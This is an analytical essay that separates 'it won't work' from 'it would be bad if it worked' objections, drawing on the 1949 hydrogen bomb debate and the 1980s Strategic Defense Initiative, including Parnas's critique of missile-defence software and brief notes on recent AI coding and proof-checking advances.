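# "It won't work" and "it would be bad if it worked": feasibility and desirability objections in AI safety arguments

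## The two objections, and the hydrogen bomb as a first example

People who oppose a large technical project usually raise one of two objections. A feasibility objection is the claim that the project will not achieve its stated goal, at all or at an acceptable cost. A desirability objection is the claim that achieving the goal would make things worse. Both are common in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics think that nobody will build a machine far more capable than people, while others expect someone to build one and think it should not be built. People raised the same objections in the earlier debate over missile defence, and now raise them about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it.

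A project works if it achieves its stated goal, which is whatever its backers say it will achieve. Backers often have several goals, one inside another, so it helps to ask which one a critic has in mind. A bomb can explode as its designers intended without making the country that owns it any safer. Doubts about whether it will explode and whether it will make the country safer are both feasibility objections, but they concern different goals.

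Neither objection implies the other. Someone can believe that a thing won't work, that it would be bad if it worked, both, or neither, and people have taken all four positions. Three of the examples here come from the 1949 American debate over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The atomic bombs of the time drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would draw most of its energy from the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

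Gordon Dean, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, thought the hydrogen bomb might be worth having. In the commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, he argued that the Soviet Union might put off a war if it knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), thought the bomb would probably work but recommended against making it. Nine days before their report, the committee's chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had sounded less confident about the engineering. He wrote to James Conant, a fellow member, that he was "not sure the miserable thing will work" and that he saw danger in relying on it to save the country.

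Missile defence provides an example of the fourth position, which is to doubt that something would work but welcome it if it did. *A Shield in Space* (Lakoff and York, 1989) quotes a 1967 address in which Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, said that no existing or prospective system would put an impenetrable shield over the United States. He added that the country would gladly pay several times the estimated price for an impenetrable one.

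| | Expects it to work | Doubts that it will work |
|---|---|---|
| **Success would be good** | Dean on the hydrogen bomb, 1949: it might deter a Soviet attack | McNamara on a missile shield, 1967: worth paying for, but missiles would get through |
| **Success would be bad** | General Advisory Committee on the hydrogen bomb, 30 October 1949: better than even odds, and nobody should build it | Oppenheimer on the hydrogen bomb, 21 October 1949: it may not work, and relying on it is dangerous |

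Oppenheimer moved from one of the lower cells to the other. His letter to Conant also called it folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed a report that gave the weapon better than even odds of success, along with a statement that nobody should ever produce one. His opposition grew as his estimate of success rose, so it could not have been only doubt about the engineering. The position in the lower right-hand cell is consistent, though critics who hold it are accused of inconsistency.

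Some complaints look like desirability objections but are not, because the harm they describe does not depend on the project succeeding. Lakoff and York, writing about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, expected no comprehensive defence in the foreseeable future, but warned that the hope of one could prevent deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. This is harm without success, meaning damage done because people believe in, fund or deploy a system that falls short of its goal. A critic who is certain that a project will fail can therefore still have a reason to oppose it.

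### What "it won't work" can mean

Feasibility objections come in three strengths, and different evidence defeats each of them.

A critic may hold that the project is impossible in principle, as a perpetual-motion machine is. Refuting this claim requires showing that the critic has the laws of nature wrong or has applied them to the wrong thing; better engineering is not enough. A more modest critic holds that the project is impossible with present methods, because nobody has a workable design even though no law of nature forbids one. A single good idea can quickly overturn that objection. Or the critic may grant that engineers could build the thing but say that it is not worth the cost, because the same money, material and people would achieve more elsewhere. New physics may be irrelevant to this objection, but a fall in the project's price or a rise in the price of the alternative can defeat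 it.

The advisers of 1949 based their doubts about feasibility on a specific technical problem, which was how to ignite the fusion reaction. Their report describes a design in which a fission bomb might set off fusion in deuterium with the help of tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form of hydrogen. Once ignition was solved, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. The committee listed what the programme still needed: a supply of tritium, more theoretical work on how the material would behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, engineering designs, and instrumented tests. It also warned that no experiment short of a real explosion would add much to anyone's confidence in a given design. Many tests might be necessary before the designers had a working model or could be sure that none was possible.

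The committee said it could not tell whether the Super would damage more or less area per dollar than fission bombs, and it saw no chance that a smaller Super would be an economical substitute for them. It expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds, and 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100. Most of the extra energy hits ground that a smaller blast would already flatten. Making tritium for the Super would also leave less plutonium for other weapons, since a reactor makes tritium with neutrons that could have made plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that by 1956 a programme of Supers might not greatly increase the area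 the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with making more fission bombs.

### What the two objections predict

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the objections part company as technology improves. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, S the value of success, F the value of failure and K the cost of trying. Take the world without the project as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

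EV = pS + (1 − p)F − K

A feasibility objector says that p is too low or K is too high, while a desirability objector says that S is negative. F includes any harm that occurs without success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that failure does some damage (F = −20) and the attempt costs K = 10. If success is worth S = 100, then EV = 120p − 30, so the project breaks even at p = 0.25 and is worth doing at any higher p. If success is harmful, with S = −50, then EV = −30p − 30, which is negative at every p.

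| Chance of success, p | EV if S = 100 | EV if S = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −18 | −33 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −37.5 |
| 0.5 | +30 | −45 |
| 0.9 | +78 | −57 |

At p = 0.1 both critics oppose the project, and an onlooker might take them for allies. But p rises as capability grows, where capability means what the technology can do at a given time, as measured by tests or use. A pure feasibility objector, who agrees that success is worth 100 and doubts only that it will happen, has to change sides once p passes 0.25. Anyone who still objects at p = 0.9 either disbelieves the evidence or had some other objection all along. A desirability objector need not change sides, and in this example has more reason to object after each successful test.

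EV rises with p when S is greater than F and falls when S is less than F, so some desirability objectors have no reason to dread progress. Someone who put S at −10 would regard a working system as less bad than a broken one, and EV would rise from −29 at p = 0.1 to −21 at p = 0.9, still well below zero. Better odds also can't answer the objection that a project costs too much if S is only 5, because EV is S − K when success is certain and the project still loses 5, though a cheaper project might satisfy that critic.

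The formula treats success as all or nothing, which suits a bomb that either ignites or does not. But many projects partly succeed, producing a system that does some of what its backers promised, enough to change how people act. A fuller calculation would give that outcome its own probability and value, and the value could be higher or lower than both S and F.

### The advice of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several scientists and members of Congress wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice, and eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

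They gave the weapon a "better than even chance" of existing within five years if the effort was imaginative and concerted, but none of them would endorse that effort. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, argued in a majority statement that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They warned that a weapon with no upper limit on its power might become a weapon of genocide, and they were alarmed by the possible global effects of radioactivity from even a few very large explosions. They wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language in a separate statement, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but the policy they proposed was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other nations into a joint pledge not to build it, whereas the majority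 would have renounced it without conditions.

In the formula's terms, this is a desirability objection with p above one half. The committee had real technical doubts and said that its reasons came in large part from the technical nature of the weapon, but the two statements would stand even without those doubts. The majority even wrote that, until world opinion had shifted, humanity would be "far better off" if nobody showed that the weapon could be built. Someone who objected only on feasibility would have no reason to write that, since a demonstration would answer their objection.

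The obvious reply was that the Soviet Union might build a Super whatever the United States did. The committee's majority had already conceded that American restraint might not stop a Soviet programme, but argued that an American programme would not deter one either. It added that if the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super.

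All five commissioners accepted the technical estimate but disagreed about what to do, which is good evidence that the estimate was not what divided them. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against development. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow about international control of such weapons and, if that failed, an American Super, as long as the Defense Department agreed. Lilienthal combined the two objections. Heeventually told Truman that the Super would not increase the country's overall strength, because the extra damage it could do to Russia was not significant, which is an objection to its feasibility as a means to security. He also objected to its desirability, arguing that starting the programme would persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace, and would deepen the American public's faith in atomic weapons as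 a cheap answer to its security problems. Both harms could begin when the programme was announced, long before anyone knew whether the bomb would ignite.

Truman sided with the supporters and, on 31 January 1950, directed the commission to go on with the work.

### The design of 1951, and Oppenheimer's testimony

For a year the feasibility objection grew stronger. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and several colleagues calculated that the existing design would need far more tritium than its supporters had assumed, and that even then the deuterium might not keep burning. Early in 1951 Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller devised a new design, in which a fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy casing and the fusion fuel sits apart from it. Radiation from the fission explosion fills the casing and drives a violent compression of the fuel before it ignites, which makes the fuel burn much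 more readily. The objection that existing methods could not work did not apply to this new design.

The United States exploded a device of this kind on 1 November 1952, three years after the committee had given a five-year estimate. The yield was about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, within the range the commission had given Truman. The majority had also written that the Russians were by no means certain to have such a weapon within a decade. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the first Soviet test to 1955.

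By then Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition, and he had to explain both the opposition and the change under oath. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, held a closed hearing over four weeks in April and May 1954, and then revoked the clearance. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* contain the full record, including the passages that officials cut from the version of 1954. (In December 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision.)

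Oppenheimer told the hearing that the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense. It was therefore possible, he said, to argue also that "you did not want it even if you could have it". He called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining problems were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with the weapon once the country had it.

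The "therefore" does not follow logically, because whether anyone should want the bomb never depended on whether the 1949 design was any good, and the majority statement does not claim that it did. If the bomb was as undesirable as that statement held, a design that was nearly certain to work made the case against the programme stronger. Oppenheimer was describing how the argument went among the people involved. Opponents of the weapon could get a hearing for the view that it was unwanted while the technical case for it was weak, but not once that case was strong. Elsewhere in the testimony he said that scientists in general behave this way. When they see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success".

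This account calls for some caution, because Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him, which gave him a motive to present it as a technical judgement that had changed with the facts. Milestone Documents instead attributes his reversal largely to the fact that a Soviet hydrogen bomb had come to seem inevitable. The two accounts are fairly compatible. A design that worked for the United States would also work for the Soviet Union, so the discovery of 1951 raised the odds for both countries and made it harder to believe that American restraint would leave the world without the weapon. That changes S, because the value of having the bomb now depends on a comparison with a world in which only the Soviet Union has it. A desirability objector can consistently change sides for such a reason. But the committee had already replied to the Soviet argument in 1949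 by pointing to the existing stock of atomic bombs, and Teller and Ulam's design did not weaken that reply.

The physicist Herbert York, Lakoff's co-author on missile defence, had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 largely to work on hydrogen bombs. He returned to the committee's report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, after it had been declassified. By then both superpowers had many thermonuclear weapons and nobody could doubt that they worked, but York judged that the committee's opposition had been basically correct.

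## The case that a missile shield would not work

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced on television that the United States would look for a defence against nuclear missiles. He asked American scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". Until then each superpower had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter the other, and a 1972 treaty limited each to a hundred launchers for shooting missiles down. Lakoff and York found that Reagan made the decision without asking specialists in defence technology or strategy to review it. Reagan made clear that he wanted to protect people, not just missile silos, and he offered to share the results with the Soviet Union.

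A government team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, then studied the technology. Its *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* describes a "technically feasible" plan of research and development, which does not mean that the shield itself was feasible. In 1984 the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (the SDI office) to run the research. Officials soon described more modest aims than the president's, so people arguing about whether the shield would work were sometimes judging it against different goals.

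### Three chances to stop a missile

*Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the SDI office on computing, describes three main phases in a long-range missile's flight. The planners wanted weapons for each. In the boost phase, the rocket motors burn for several minutes. The missile is then a large, fragile target, and its exhaust makes it easy to find. Destroying it then also destroys everything it carries. Once the motors stop, the missile releases a vehicle called a bus, which sends about ten warheads along slightly different paths and can scatter decoys among them. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and any decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall back through the atmosphere, which may leave the defence as little as 40 seconds.

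Several layers are appealing because each has to deal only with what the previous one missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 warheads are launched and each of three layers stops 90 per cent of those that reach it. The boost-phase weapons let 1,000 through, the midcourse weapons 100 and the terminal weapons 10. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, though a far smaller one than 10,000. But this result holds only if a failure in one layer does not make a failure in the next more likely. If the warheads that escape the boost phase overload the midcourse defence, or if one programming error affects all three layers, many more will get through.

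The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, knew of no physical law that ruled out a layered defence. But its report *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) concluded that defending all or nearly all American cities did "not appear feasible" if the Soviet Union was free to build whatever forces it liked. The office thought the United States could probably protect its cities this well only if both countries also agreed to deep cuts in their offensive weapons, so achieving Reagan's goal depended partly on Soviet consent.

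### Decoys, countermeasures and vulnerable satellites

In 1983 many people expected a missile shield to rely heavily on lasers and particle beams. A study group from the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, examined these weapons in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987). The group compared what experimenters had already achieved with what a shield would need.

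| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Further improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride or deuterium fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which uses short-lived gas molecules | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 metres | About 10,000 times the distance, to reach 1,000 kilometres |

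The supporting equipment was also far from ready. The group expected each large satellite to need a nuclear reactor just for its routine operation, which could mean a hundred or more reactors in orbit. Putting the lasers on the ground would avoid the need for some of those reactors, but lasers can't fire through cloud. The United States would have to build five ground lasers, far enough apart to have different weather, to have a 99.7 per cent chance of a clear sky over at least one.

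The physicists said that nobody had enough information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and that getting it would take a decade or more of intensive research. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought even this was too pessimistic, and disputed the study on ten technical issues in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (1987). Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel, who had led the study, answered him point by point. Meanwhile the SDI office had shifted its emphasis to interceptors that destroy a target by colliding with it. The gaps in the table are not an objection to these interceptors, just as the objections to the 1949 hydrogen bomb design did not apply to the 1951 design. Other objections apply to a shield whatever weapon it uses.

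One objection is that boost-phase weapons have to be in orbit, and satellites in low orbits can't hover over Soviet missile fields. The Eastport Study Group assumed a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres, which covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only one satellite in forty would be within range. If it launched them from across an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about a tenth would be. The Soviet Union could therefore force the United States to add satellites all around the world by adding missiles at a single site.

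In the midcourse phase, a balloon decoy travels along the same path as a warhead, because there is no air in space to slow the lighter object more. The American Physical Society group calculated that the Soviet missiles of the time could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. A boost-phase defence that stopped 80 per cent of the missiles would still leave 100,000 objects for the midcourse weapons to track and sort. If that was more than they could handle, the group expected their performance to collapse suddenly instead of declining in proportion. The atmosphere would separate the balloons from the warheads on re-entry, but the defence would then have only seconds to act.

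The Soviet Union could also build missiles that burned out faster, leaving less time for boost-phase weapons, or add protective coatings. The physicists thought these countermeasures might be easier and cheaper than the beam weapons they would defeat. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), the SDI office had adopted the criteria of Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, which required a defence to be effective, able to survive attack, and easier to maintain than to counter.

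Supporters expected the shield to pass the cost test. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argues that computers, sensors and orbital launches were becoming cheaper, while offensive missiles relied on mature technology with less room to improve. It treats as extreme a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the shield. But the chairman of the committee that reviewed the physicists' study wrote that too little was known about the hardware even to estimate what a given level of defence would cost.

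The Soviet Union could attack the satellites, even while the United States was still putting them in place. The satellites would follow predictable orbits and carry mirrors and sensors more fragile than a warhead. The American Physical Society group called their survival "highly questionable". The Office of Technology Assessment was especially worried about nuclear weapons launched straight up at the satellites. The Soviet Union could have large numbers of these weapons by the mid-1990s. SDI officials replied that protective measures would be adequate.

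Better technology would not necessarily help the defenders. A laser needs much less power to damage a satellite than to destroy a missile, so a Soviet programme could fail to produce its own shield and still threaten the American one.

By 1988 the SDI office was proposing to start with collision interceptors in orbit and on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that, on optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy them between 1995 and 2000, and that they might stop from a few to "a modest fraction" of the warheads in a Soviet attack. Such a system might have been useful, but it would not have made nuclear weapons obsolete.

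### Parnas's argument about software

In *The problem of missile defence*, a review of Rebecca Slayton's history of these disputes, the physicist Philip Webber (2014) judged that the physics problems could probably be solved with enough money and that the computing problems were harder. David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made the best-known case for that view. He had helped develop the software of the American navy's A-7 attack aircraft. In 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel of nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise on the computers that would run the battle. He attended one meeting and resigned on 28 June.

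Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter, and a journal later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He introduced them by saying that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments" and that he had spent years on military projects without objecting to them. Only the last essay comes near a political question. Some colleagues had told him that the software could not work but that the programme should continue because it would pay for good research. Parnas asked whether that was honest, said he was no expert on moral issues, and then argued that the Defense Department was bad at choosing research anyway.

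His technical argument begins with a difference between software and most other things engineers build. A small change in the load on a beam causes a small change in how far it bends, so an engineer who tests a few loads can be confident about the loads in between. Computer hardware doesn't behave like this, but it consists of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. A large program has neither advantage. A slightly different input may send it down a path nobody has tested, and there are too many paths to test them all.

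Parnas then argued that the shield's program would have to tell warheads from decoys without its programmers knowing the characteristics of either. They would need this information to decide how the program should recognise targets, how often it should take readings and how it should filter out noise. The Soviet Union could conceal the information or change some of the characteristics on the day of the attack. The program would also have to run on whichever computers, sensors and communication links were still working. Engineers can design for equipment failures that are rare, independent and similar to past ones, but an enemy would be trying to cause many unfamiliar failures at once.

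Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before it was needed. Programmers test even minor changes to a military aircraft's software extensively on the ground and then in flights that closely imitate battle, yet errors still appear in combat.

The program would also have to work the first time, because a missile attack might last half an hour and leave no time for repairs. People make software reliable by using it, finding its faults and correcting them. As examples, Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships, and notes about bugs on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

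Finally, nobody could write a specification they had good reason to trust. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, and this one would have to include assumptions about an attack that nobody had seen. If a computer writes a program from a mistaken specification, the program will contain the mistake, and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification will not reveal it.

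Parnas concluded that the builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence," that they had succeeded. He told the *New York Times* that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it" (Mohr, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, 1985). This is slightly different from predicting that the shield would fail, since a shield nobody trusted might still work. But a country could hardly give up its nuclear deterrent in exchange for a shield it had no reason to trust, so the lack of confidence alone would defeat the goal of 1983.

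### McCarthy and the Eastport panel

Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. He said the research was meant to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had named artificial intelligence, conceded much less. In the notes and drafts of *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevented even the most complex program from being verified. He wrote that simulations could be more demanding than a real battle, and that computers could check mathematical proofs that parts of the program were correct. He added that the shield could deter an attack without being perfect, and that Soviet countermeasures would also depend on programs that were hard to debug. In a shorter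 draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise "in order to support the anti-SDI cause".

In a paragraph below a row of asterisks in the July file, McCarthy, or possibly someone else, also complains that people had confused SDI's "scientific merit" with its "political desirability". The warning is fair, but it applies to both sides. In his drafts, McCarthy calls SDI a "vital project" and an effort to end mutual assured destruction, though his revision notes include an instruction to delete the words about ending it. A critic's motive doesn't affect whether anyone can test the software.

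McCarthy's best example was the program that AT&T used to switch telephone calls. He wrote that it had worked when engineers turned it on, although they had never tested it end to end. The comparison was rough, and he gave the program's length as about 10 million instructions in July and nearly 50 million lines in August. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the opposite lesson from telephones, noting that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Unlike telephone calls, a missile attack would also be designed to defeat the system that had to handle it.

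McCarthy and Parnas both started from the fact that nobody knew what the software would have to do. McCarthy concluded that critics could not know the software was impossible, and he expected the requirements to become clear once engineers had chosen the sensors and weapons. Parnas expected some requirements to stay unknown until the battle, because the enemy would decide them. McCarthy's point about the laws of computer science is a good answer to someone who thinks large programs can never be reliable, but it does little to answer Parnas here, because the missing information was about Soviet weapons.

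The panel that Parnas had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, gave the official reply in December 1985. It concluded that the computers and software could be built with technology that could exist "within the next several years". Parnas had complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, but the panel also criticised the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as an extra that would take less than 5 per cent of the budget. It did not consider most of these designs feasible.

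The panel proposed simplifying the software by making the shield less coordinated. Groups of satellites would fight largely on their own, under a loose central command. The panel estimated that tight coordination, which would, for example, stop two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Looser coordination would also make testing easier. Nobody has ever tested a full nuclear attack, but planners trust their missiles because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If a missile hits the target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect roughly the same proportion in war. Similarly, tests of a few loosely connected groups of satellites might show how well all of them would perform.

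This is a good answer to the fear that one fault would spread through the whole network, but it is less convincing about mistakes that every group shares. If all the satellites run the same program, one unfamiliar decoy may fool all of them, however little they communicate. The panel recommended several different designs for this reason, but it also wanted research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same errors.

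The panel agreed with Parnas on many of the facts. It expected the software to contain errors, thought a full test impossible short of war, and did not expect AI, automatic programming or proofs to be enough by themselves. But it had an easier goal than he did, which was a system that would leave Soviet planners unable to count on a successful attack. A shield that nobody fully trusts may be good enough for that, because the attacker can't rely on its failing.

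Parnas and Charles Seitz, one of the Eastport members, later sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report, though this did not commit them to its conclusions. The office found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* (1988) reported this as a likely failure. SDI officials answered that the country had already deployed other weapons, including the Minuteman missile, without complete tests.

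### What better computing can change

Parnas's case did not depend on whether a shield was desirable, so it should weaken as technology makes its premises false. Progress is much more likely to overturn some of those premises than others.

| Parnas's premise | Can better computing remove it? |
|---|---|
| People can't write so large a program reliably | Largely, with better tools or programs that write programs |
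| Proofs work only for small programs | Yes, in principle |
| Programmers have no experience of a similar system | Partly, through prototypes and simulations |
| Nobody can repair the program during the battle | Partly, if a machine can make repairs in minutes |
| Nobody can write a trustworthy specification | Only in part, because the enemy controls some of the facts |
| Nobody can test the system realistically | Only in part, because a simulated enemy is still the defenders' guess |

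Parnas was most pessimistic about tools that have since improved greatly. He called automatic programming a euphemism for using a more convenient programming language, and he doubted that it would change much. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing in which the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. In fairness to Parnas, he had said that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to let him build the shield's software, and those years ended in 2005.

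The AI that Parnas dismissed was also a different technology from today's. Its programmers questioned human experts and turned their answers into rules, and Parnas doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Today's models learn from large amounts of data, so they don't need an expert to state the rules, but they do need relevant data, and a defender would have no recordings of a secret decoy. Parnas also complained that one never knows when a rule-based program will fail, and that is still a reasonable complaint about today's models.

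Proof has also advanced. The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and he distrusted long proofs that only their author had read. Computers can now check such proofs. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers by one of its models. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reported that about 45 per cent of them came with proof code that a computer can check. These were theorems, not weapons software, so the figure does not show how large a program anyone could verify. But it supports McCarthy's faith in machine-checked proof much more than it supports Parnas's doubts.

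None of this supplies the missing specification. Suppose a specification defines decoys as colder than warheads, but the Soviet Union has put small heaters in its decoy balloons. Even if an AI system wrote the program without error and a computer checked the proof of every line, the shield would still fire at the balloons. Better sensors and spying would help the defenders avoid such mistakes. A program that detected the error and rewrote itself during the attack might also help, but this was not a serious prospect in 1985, and the new version would be used with even less testing than the old one.

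The lack of a test is a similar problem. Faster computers can run millions of simulated attacks, and AI systems can invent attacks that the designers never thought of. The Eastport panel wanted teams of people to invent such attacks. These methods may uncover many faults, but they can't rule out an attack that only the enemy has thought of, and the enemy can use the same tools to look for one. Facing an opponent that had few missiles and no good decoys, or that had agreed to limit them, would help most.

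## The case that a working shield would be dangerous

Doubts about whether a shield would work are not reasons to oppose one that does. According to Dissent's *Missile Defense*, a later attack on such systems, opponents who ask only for proof of performance "concede the principle that a working system would be a good thing". Sixteen days after Reagan's speech, Graham and Fossedal (1983), in *A Defense That Defends…*, asked separately whether America could build a defence and whether it wanted to. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, answered yes to both. Many strategists, reasoning from the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought the country should not want a shield.

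### Mutual vulnerability and the treaty of 1972

Two countries deter each other by mutual vulnerability when each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Neither has a reason to strike first, because it would be destroyed in return. This works only if the weapons are hard to destroy and the people are easy to kill, which is why Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* describes the central assumption as "offense is good and defense bad". *Star Wars* (Caldwell, 1985), a review for a State Department seminar, recounts how the idea became American doctrine under McNamara in the mid-1960s. The doctrine is usually called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. McNamara judged that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be enough to deter an attack.

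Strategists speak of crisis stability when neither side would gain by striking first, and arms-race stability when neither has a constant reason to build more weapons. A shield could upset both, because a country whose missiles might no longer get through would want more of them, and in a crisis it might fire them while it still could. *Blair on the fragility of nuclear deterrence* (2016) quotes a 1985 book in which Bruce Blair wrote that a side might strike first if it thought its power to retaliate could be "suddenly nullified". The stronger side, he wrote, might see this coming and strike even sooner.

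Both superpowers tried to build defences in the 1960s anyway. The Soviet Union deployed interceptors, and the United States, partly in response, developed missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union then did the same. Lakoff and York conclude that the only sure result of deploying defences was to invite better offensive weapons. By one American estimate at the time, stopping new Soviet missiles would cost 20 times as much as the missiles.

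In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and tried to persuade him that unreliable defences would only disturb the balance. An essay in The New York Review of Books says that Soviet leaders gradually came to agree. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, later only one, and prohibited the development of space-based defences.

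Lakoff and York say that leaders on both sides accepted the treaty because nobody knew how to build an effective defence and because limiting defences would reduce the incentive to add missiles. Better technology could one day make defences effective without removing that incentive. Reagan's proposal therefore alarmed even people willing to assume the shield would work.

Some of them thought a president could not simply give up mutual vulnerability. Strategic Simplicity's *Variable MADness* attributes to the political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser the view that MAD, once established, is "a fact, not a policy". A working shield would change that fact, and the disagreement is about whether the result would be safer.

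### What a shield might set off

If an American shield could stop half of all Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union could restore its power to retaliate by launching twice as many. *Likely Soviet Responses to SDI*, an American analysis that assumed a first deployment after 2000, predicted that the United States would by then face more Soviet missiles, many of them mobile. It also predicted more cruise missiles, which fly low through the atmosphere and would pass underneath a shield against ballistic missiles.

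George Chapline (1986) replied that the threat of a Soviet build-up is credible only if more missiles could overcome the shield. If the United States could cancel each Soviet increase with a slight increase in its defences, the Soviet Union would be wasting its money. His logic is sound, so the arms-race objection depends partly on relative costs, which technology can change. In 1985 the costs favoured the attacker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over 'Star Wars', CON* put the ratio for defending cities at 5 or 10 to 1, even if the defenders were content to save half the buildings.

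A race between missiles and defences would also leave little room for arms control, since neither side would agree to limit the missiles it needed to get through the other's defences. In a private note of February 1985, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wondered how to square SDI with the aim of deep cuts in missiles, when both were "articles of faith with the President". Soviet officials were saying that they would have to build up their missile force if SDI went ahead.

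*The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a book about Nitze, describes remarkable advances in arms control between 1985 and 1988 and says that the outsiders who had called SDI destabilising were mistaken. These advances are good evidence against the view that a research programme alone would wreck the talks. They are much weaker evidence about a deployed shield, because the United States had not deployed one.

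Critics worried most about the years of deployment, when one side would have a partial shield and the other none. Reagan had conceded in his speech that defences "paired with offensive systems" could look aggressive. The American shield would certainly have been paired with such systems, since an official paper in the Reagan Library (2025) lists modernising American offensive nuclear forces as the first thing the country must do, ahead of research on defences. Soviet planners might fear that the United States would strike first and use the shield against their surviving missiles. In a crisis, they might also shoot at the American satellites, according to the Christian Science Monitor article.

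Supporters answered, in Caldwell's summary, that the two governments could keep talking throughout, share the technology and deploy their defences in step. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* proposed defending American missile silos early on, which would make a Soviet first strike less promising. The foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) argued that an American first strike was impossible in any case, because by its count the United States had 1,040 warheads that might destroy a missile silo and would need about 4,200. But it also said that a comprehensive Soviet shield would greatly increase the Soviet first-strike threat, because the Soviet Union did have enough such warheads. That concedes the critics' general point. The danger of a shield depends on how many of these warheads its owner has, and the United States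 could have built more.

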